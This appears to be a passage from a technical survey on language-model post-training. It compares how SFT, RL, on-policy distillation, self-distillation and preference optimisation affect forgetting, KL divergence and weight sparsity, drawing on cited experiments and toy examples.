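Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of training on on-policy text from the effect of making wrong replies less likely. 1–0 Reinforce, an on-policy method that doesn't train on wrong replies, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which makes wrong replies less likely but is off-policy, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy as the off-policy ones with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Making wrong replies less likely was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent forgetting.

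### Why RL might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a lemma about *rejection sampling*, which here means drawing replies from a policy $p$ and discarding the wrong ones. Let $S$ be the set of correct replies and $p(S)$ the policy's success rate. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the distribution of the replies that remain. Rejection sampling therefore gives the always-correct policy closest to $p$. In the toy model, that policy's distance from the starting policy is $-\ln 0.32 \approx 1.14$.

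Their theorem extends this to RL. With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy-gradient step moves the parameters in the same direction as an SFT step on the model's own correct replies. One can therefore picture RL as repeatedly discarding the wrong replies and fitting the model to the rest. The theorem shows that this process converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model if two conditions hold. First, the policies that the model can represent must form an exponential family, which the policies of neural networks generally don't. Second, each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total.

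Ordinary policy gradient fails the second condition even in the toy model. A single gradient step falls far short of a complete fit, and after $t$ steps the probability of a wrong reply is still roughly proportional to $1/t$. The error at each step is at least about that large, so the total error grows without limit, as the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ does.

The end point is different too. Because plain gradient steps favour the likelier of two tied replies, the toy model ends up writing A every time. The table compares this with other always-correct policies. (Every reply keeps a probability of at least 0.001, since the last column would otherwise be infinite.)

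| Policy | KL from the policy to the start | KL from the start to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Closest: A, B and C at their original odds | 1.12 | 3.82 |
| Nearly always A | 1.58 | 4.39 |
| Nearly always B | 2.27 | 5.08 |
| Nearly always C | 3.87 | 5.63 |

Plain policy gradient doesn't reach the closest policy, but it does end at the nearest of the policies that write a single reply. It therefore still tends to stay close, though less strongly. SFT ends wherever its demonstrations are, which could be just as near (A) or much farther away (C). An algorithm that changed each logit by the reply's advantage, without also multiplying by its probability, would preserve the odds and reach the closest policy.

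### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL causes less forgetting, but they explain it differently. They trained an image-reading Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on seven tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. SFT lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered it to 33.2%, so training on them one after another wasn't the main cause of the drop.

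Lai and colleagues define the *forgetting risk* of an update as its size in the directions that matter most for old tasks. Under some technical assumptions, they show that

$$\text{average risk of an RL update} \approx \mathrm{Var}(r) \times \text{risk of an SFT update}$$

For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. It is at most ¼ and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes reliable. On this account, RL forgets less because its updates are smaller.

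Other results make this unlikely to be the main reason. The formula assumes that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. This makes the average squared advantage 1 in any group with both right and wrong replies, which cancels the variance factor. Yet GRPO caused about as little forgetting as RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and lost 2.1 points. In 1–0 Reinforce, the average squared weight is $p$, which grows as the model improves, and that method also preserved old abilities.

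The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a simpler possible explanation. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges for the two methods, so the learning rate is less likely to explain their result.

### Does fresh text matter more than the settings?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) independently reached the same view as Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, and measured the average loss in performance on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. REINFORCE is a classic policy-gradient algorithm without GRPO's advantage term. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points; a negative loss means a slight improvement.

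| Trained on | SFT on text from a 70B model: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO, which could partly explain why it forgot little. But GRPO gained 60 points on Countdown without losing anything on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

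Another experiment by Chen and colleagues raises a problem for the lemma. They had the starting model write five replies per prompt, then used the correct ones for SFT. The lemma implies that these replies come from the closest correct policy, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. Instead, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU this way, more than the 28.9 it lost with text from the larger model. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. A model that trains repeatedly on a small, fixed sample can end up far from the distribution the sample came from. When they generated new replies at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused mild forgetting or none.

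The forgetting law also puts the two methods in this example in the wrong order. SFT on the larger model's text had the higher KL, 48.4, but caused less forgetting. Across all the models, methods and tasks tested, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the on-policy explanation. It argues that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from the settings used for SFT. With Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but also reduced the loss on earlier abilities by 9.27 points. When the MMLU experiment was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B, the worst case for SFT in the table, a gentler SFT run matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

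Developers can easily miss such settings if they look only at the new task. On chemistry, the SFT run with the best new-task score gained 2.2 points on that task over the run that best balanced new-task performance and forgetting, but it had 7.1 points more forgetting. Shorter training wouldn't have fixed this, because severe forgetting began early.

Careful tuning didn't remove every difference. When Joshi and colleagues allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on US bar exam questions, while an on-policy distillation method gained 18.5. Most of their experiments compared SFT with that method, so the evidence about RL itself is narrower. Most of the losses were on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be trouble producing a usable answer rather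 than lost knowledge.

Distillation experiments support the same conclusion. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that with a forward-KL loss, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting while keeping accuracy similar. At equal learning rates, off-policy text caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy text in nearly every comparison.

How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on text from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in Qwen3-14B, whose own writing is presumably more like Qwen3-32B's.

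These results fit the forgetting law better than the claim that on-policy text is essential. Small steps and familiar demonstrations should both keep SFT close to the starting model. Fresh on-policy text also keeps the model close, and it seems to work over a wider range of settings.

### When RL forgets

On-policy text doesn't always protect a model from forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested several RL methods on recent image-and-text tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to the model and leave it much to learn. It found catastrophic forgetting across existing methods and proposed a new one that limits how much the model's behaviour on earlier tasks can change. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation with bell curves, where RL began to cause forgetting as they moved the new target farther from the starting distribution.

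*RL Forgets!* also argues that KL on the new task is the wrong thing to control, because the KL on old tasks limits the loss on them. Controlling KL on the old tasks is mathematically more direct, but a developer may not know every ability worth protecting. The KL on old tasks also sets only an upper limit on the loss, so a larger KL does not always mean worse performance. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with SFT and then continued with RL. After RL, the model had a larger KL on the old tasks than it had after SFT alone, but it performed better on them.

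The researchers looked for an explanation in the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Of the heads that mattered for the science questions in the original model, about 68% still mattered after RL and 52% after SFT alone. This suggests that the output can change while much of the underlying computation stays the same, but the evidence comes from one small model.

### Sparse weight changes

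RL also appears to change far fewer of a model's weights than SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that RL updated as little as 5% of the weights in some cases, while SFT updated most of them. If RL does leave most weights unchanged, that could explain why it causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the pattern to *bfloat16*, a compact number format that many developers use for weights. A weight in this format changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of its size, so a weight of 0.02 needs an update of more than about 0.00008. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, and the update in one step is usually about the size of the learning rate. That is about 26 times too small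 to change a weight of 0.02. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. Many training systems also keep a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. This helps explain why fewer weights stay unchanged over a whole run than over a single step. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which used a measure designed for bfloat16, found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

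The methods therefore do change the stored weights differently, but largely because of small steps and rounding. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* likewise found that the learning rate largely governs sparsity. The original paper's best evidence for a special subnetwork is that different runs changed many of the same weights. Rounding could also produce some of that overlap, because small weights have finer steps between neighbouring values and so change more easily in every run.

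### Staying close and drifting without limit

RL's Razor describes how RL usually stays near the starting model. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's proof that language drift has no upper limit under an answer-only reward, because the reward can permit drift that the algorithm rarely produces. In the toy model, the reward permits always writing the mixed-language reply C, but policy gradient is unlikely to end there because C starts out ten times less likely than A.

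The tendency offers less protection on tasks that are new to the model. By the lemma, the closest always-correct policy is at a distance of $-\ln p(S)$, which is 1.14 when the model already succeeds 32% of the time, 4.61 at 1% and 9.21 at 0.01%. Even a perfectly conservative algorithm therefore has to move the model a long way to teach it something it almost never gets right. This matches the conditions under which models trained with RL forgot in the harder experiments, and under which Sullivan and Koller expect reasoning to drift.

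Small changes can also add up over a long run or a series of tasks, because a reward based only on the answer doesn't pull the model back. RL's Razor measures distance from the starting model, not from ordinary language, so if the starting model already writes strange reasoning, a model that stays close to it will too.

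## Methods that give token-level targets on the model's own text

SFT and RL differ in who wrote the training text, how fine-grained the training signal is, and whether training directly lowers the probability of bad text. Hybrid methods change one or two of these at a time, which helps show which difference causes a result.

| Method | Who wrote the text | Signal | Pushes bad text down directly | What it needs |
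|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | someone else | per token | no | demonstrations |
| SFT on the model's own correct replies | an earlier version of the model | per reply (keep or discard) | no | a verifier |
| Preference optimisation | anyone, often in advance | per pair of replies | yes | labelled pairs |
| RL with GRPO | the model | per reply | yes | a verifier or reward model |
| RL with step rewards | the model | per step | yes | labels for steps, or a model that scores them |
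| On-policy distillation | the model | per token | yes, if the teacher finds it unlikely | a teacher model |
| Self-distillation | the model | per token | yes, if the teacher finds it unlikely | a solution or feedback for the teacher's prompt |
| Mixed objectives | the model and someone else | both kinds | yes, in the model's own replies | demonstrations and a verifier |

### On-policy distillation step by step

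On-policy distillation trains a *student* model with the help of a *teacher*, usually a stronger model:

1. The student writes a reply, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the reply and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same prompt and preceding text. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. The training software compares the two models' probabilities at each position and moves the student towards the teacher.

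The usual loss adds up a reverse KL divergence over the positions in the student's reply, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Computing this exactly requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student wrote, and gives it its own advantage in an ordinary RL update:

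$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the toy model writes reply D, "The answer is 48." The teacher and the student both start with "The" 80% of the time, so that token gets an advantage of 0. After "The answer is", the teacher gives "48" a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.75, so "48" gets an advantage of ln(0.05/0.75) ≈ −2.71. GRPO would give both tokens the same negative advantage.

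Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced a general form of the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between the models and sets λ, the share of training text that the student writes. The rest comes from a fixed dataset. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter T5 model into students with 77 to 800 million parameters. When the students wrote all the training text, they improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation as with earlier distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students had SFT first, because the teacher's feedback is of little use on text that makes no sense.

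The direction of the KL matters for tokens that the student rarely writes. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.02 while the teacher gives it 0.50. The gradient pushing up that token's logit is 0.48 under the forward KL, but only 0.08 under the reverse KL. On-policy distillation with the reverse KL therefore has some of RL's difficulty with rare text, even though it gives a target for each token, as SFT does. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reverse KL made outputs less varied but often better, and that the best choice depended on the task.

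### How much the finer signal saves

Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation in October 2025 on Qwen3-8B-Base, after SFT on 400,000 reasoning examples had brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of distillation raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. It would have used an estimated 9 times as much computation as distillation if the examples already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

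The developers of Qwen3 compared the method with RL from a similar starting point:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computation, but it used a stronger model as the teacher. A full count would include the computation used to train that teacher.

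In a second experiment, Thinking Machines removed the advantage of a stronger teacher by training Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Both runs used on-policy text and the same architecture, so neither factor can explain the difference. Distillation's token-level targets explain part of it, but RL also had to find a good way of solving the problems by trial and error, while distillation only had to copy it. Thinking Machines suggests that RL uses most of its computation for this search.

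### What the student inherits

On-policy distillation rewards text that the teacher would be likely to write, whether or not it is better. Suppose the teacher in the toy example usually replies with a bare number and starts with "The" only 10% of the time. "The" then gets an advantage of ln(0.10/0.80) ≈ −2.08. In the correct reply A ("The answer is 42."), this outweighs the +1.34 for "42". A reward based only on the answer would score a correct reply the same in either style, but distillation pushes the model toward the teacher's style.

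Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, show that the student can also inherit the teacher's limitations. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved and trained it with its own pre-RL version as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its pre-RL score. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. The two teachers evidently gave almost the same predictions on the student's text, despite their different scores.

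A better score therefore doesn't make a model a better teacher. When Li and colleagues distilled two 4-billion-parameter models with similar scores into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with the student's was the better teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the same student and found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. Its explanation is that a teacher's effectiveness depends on how well its token scores separate the student's correct replies from its wrong ones. For badly matched models, Li and colleagues found that it helped to start with SFT on the teacher's text, which brings the student's habits closer to the teacher's.

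Developers can also use this inheritance to restore abilities that fine-tuning has weakened. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%.

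### When the student's text is already wrong

The teacher grades each token given everything before it, including the student's mistakes. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which can solve the problem, penalises the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

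In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make training counterproductive on problems the student usually gets wrong. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using 904 problems the student solved at most 75% of the time. The KL divergence between student and teacher fell, but none of the variants they tried improved the student's AIME score. Training with the same software raised a weaker student's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

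Their explanation applies mainly to the text after a mistake. In reply D, the text before "48" is fine, so the teacher can penalise the mistake itself. But in a long chain of thought with an early error, most of the tokens come after the error, and on those tokens the student learns how the teacher would continue from it. The size of the harm is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and the results varied. Three runs of one variant changed the score by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%.

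Li and colleagues also report that the teacher's feedback gets worse further into a long reply, and that instability starts in the later tokens. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's guidance on the student's text can be unreliable, and that errors arise when the two models split text into tokens differently. Their modified objective improved performance by 19.8% over the version that scores only the sampled token.

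### A model as its own teacher

*Self-distillation* doesn't need a stronger model. The same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution. The student doesn't see this information and has to learn to write what the teacher would write with it.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a demonstration as the teacher's extra information. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% of the calls right without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. The teacher therefore used the demonstration's content while keeping more of the model's own way of writing than the SFT model did.

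This matters most when the demonstrations leave something out. SFT on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its replies. Self-distillation raised the accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length. In another test, the researchers taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and SFT 80%.

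Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the on-policy text was necessary. They kept the same teacher but trained the student on text the teacher had written, once with ordinary SFT and once with the teacher's full probabilities. Both did worse than training on the student's own text. The version with full probabilities had as detailed a signal as the on-policy method, so its worse result is good evidence that on-policy text matters in itself, though the evidence comes from only one task.

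The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, so the comparisons with SFT aren't at equal compute. A 3-billion-parameter model, which made poor use of the demonstrations in its prompt, learned less from the method than from SFT. Student models also began some replies with "Based on the text...", although their prompts included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

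Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback instead, in a method called SDPO. The teacher's prompt might include an error message from a failed program or, if another rollout succeeded, that rollout's solution. To separate the effect of this extra information from that of scoring each token, they averaged the teacher's token scores into a single number per reply. This version still beat GRPO on coding problems, and versions with finer signals did better still, so both the extra information and the finer signal seemed to help.

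Error messages also provide a signal when every rollout fails. SDPO was tested on coding questions for which fewer than 3% of the starting model's sets of 64 attempts contained a correct solution. Training on one question at a time, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from on these questions until the first success.

### Which gains survive a new test

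SDPO's main coding result was 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO. But both methods trained and were scored on the same 131 problems, with only some of the program tests held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into separate training and test sets and ran both methods for 200 steps:

| Change on unseen problems, in points | GRPO | SDPO |
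|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO learned the training problems faster, and its programs usually passed the held-back tests for those problems, but it didn't become better at solving new ones. The pattern was similar in science. Hübotter and colleagues reported each method's best accuracy within five hours on the same hardware, which averaged about 70% for SDPO and 67% for GRPO across science and tool use. In the longer comparison by Adhinarta and colleagues, models trained with the two methods ended up about equally accurate on the subject used for training. But SDPO training in any one of four sciences lowered accuracy in the other subjects by an average of 7 to 17 points, while GRPO training slightly raised it.

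One likely reason is that a teacher model given the solution can answer without expressing doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" in the replies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model used about 183 per reply when it worked alone and 9 when it had a full solution in its prompt. SFT on 800 correct replies written without the solution lowered the model's AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while SFT on 800 correct replies written with it lowered the score to 20.2%.

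Every reply in both datasets was correct and came from the same model, so neither correctness nor an outside writer can explain the gap. But the replies written with help were only a sixth as long, so the model may have lost useful reasoning steps as well as its expressions of doubt. To test the effect of those expressions themselves, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO. The model's replies became shorter and less accurate, though less so than with SDPO. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) likewise found that this kind of feedback can damage how reasoning models search for a solution.

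These results conflict with the theory behind self-distillation. For one prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, a step towards the tilted target $\pi_\star$ changes the parameters in the same direction as a policy-gradient step. Self-distillation should therefore work like RL if the teacher, a model with the solution in its prompt, behaves like $\pi_\star$. But $\pi_\star$ preserves the original odds of correct replies relative to each other, including long and hesitant ones, whereas the real teacher strongly favours short, confident ones.

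Giving the teacher extra information sometimes makes little difference. OPSD, another self-distillation method, uses Qwen3 with thinking mode on as the teacher and with it off as the student. The student writes the replies, and the teacher only assigns probabilities to their text. Adhinarta and colleagues varied what the teacher saw. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics competitions with thinking off, which was 19.3% before training.

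| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| One for a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Almost all of the gain came from copying the thinking mode, and the student did best when the teacher had no solution. Many of the students' replies contained the marker that ends a thinking block, although no such block was open.

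The same researchers found that the first OPSD update to the Qwen models pointed slightly away from the direction that would raise reward on new problems. This poorly predicts the outcome of a whole run, because it was also true of the version that went on to score 44.6%, but it does show that a steady signal can still be biased. The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, similarly points out that some of the tokens on which teacher and student differ most may differ only in style.

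A teacher that only assigns probabilities also generates no reasoning before it scores the text. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites evidence that finding an error in a chain of thought can require reasoning.

### Selecting, comparing and mixing replies

*SFT on the model's own correct replies*, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, needs only a verifier. It lets a developer choose which of the model's existing behaviours to strengthen, but it did worse than GRPO in Chaudhry's comparison. Training on the model's own text can do harm even without filtering. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own samples, which should have left it unchanged on average, but its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They attribute this to small differences between each batch and the model's true probabilities, which cause errors that add up once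 the model has changed.

*Preference optimisation* trains on pairs of replies, one labelled better than the other. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for $\pi_\star$ in reverse. If the model were already the optimum for some reward, that reward would be $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. For a better reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with σ for the function that turns a score difference into a probability, it minimises

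$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This lets a developer mark a particular reply as bad, which Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, says SFT structurally cannot do. But the loss depends only on how the probability of one reply changes relative to the other's. Suppose A is the better reply and D the worse one. If A falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and D from 0.60 to 0.06, the loss with β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model now writes the better reply half as often. The probability that A and D lose can go to any other reply, including the one about trains. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant that adds an SFT loss to keep the model from over-optimising the comparison.

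When the model wrote the bad text itself, it can be enough to only lower that text's probability. Jiang and colleagues cite a method that trains only on wrong rollouts and often matches or beats standard RL. This is less risky than lowering the probability of rare text from a dataset, because a rollout is usually something the model was likely to write, and the probability it loses can go to plausible alternatives.

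*Rewards for individual steps* show which part of a long solution went wrong. Unlike a teacher's token probabilities, they can give two differently worded versions of a valid step the same score. The scores usually come from people who label steps, or from a second model that has learned to score them. Jiang and colleagues describe SRL, which avoids this extra labeling by dividing an expert's solution into steps and rewarding the model for matching them. However, a valid step that the expert didn't take may earn less.

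*Mixed objectives* add an imitation term to the reward. Agarwal and colleagues proposed one that combines RL with on-policy distillation, where $D$ is the distance between teacher and student on the student's text:

$$\max_\theta\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

The reward can correct the teacher's errors, and the teacher determines the wording that the reward leaves open. An SFT term does the same with demonstrations in place of the teacher. If 70% of the demonstrations are reply A and 30% are reply B, and both are correct, a model that writes them in those proportions fully satisfies both the SFT term and the reward. If some demonstrations are wrong, the two terms conflict, and the weight α determines the compromise. Jiang and colleagues list methods that adjust this weight during training, and one that divides a single reply between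 the two losses, applying SFT to an opening taken from a demonstration and RL to the model's continuation.

Mixing GRPO's advantages with SDPO's can also help when the self-teacher is weak. When Hübotter and colleagues gave GRPO's advantages 90% of the weight and SDPO's 10%, Qwen3-0.6B did significantly better than with SDPO alone. On larger models, the mixture did slightly worse than SDPO alone, but that comparison used the coding problems the models had trained on.
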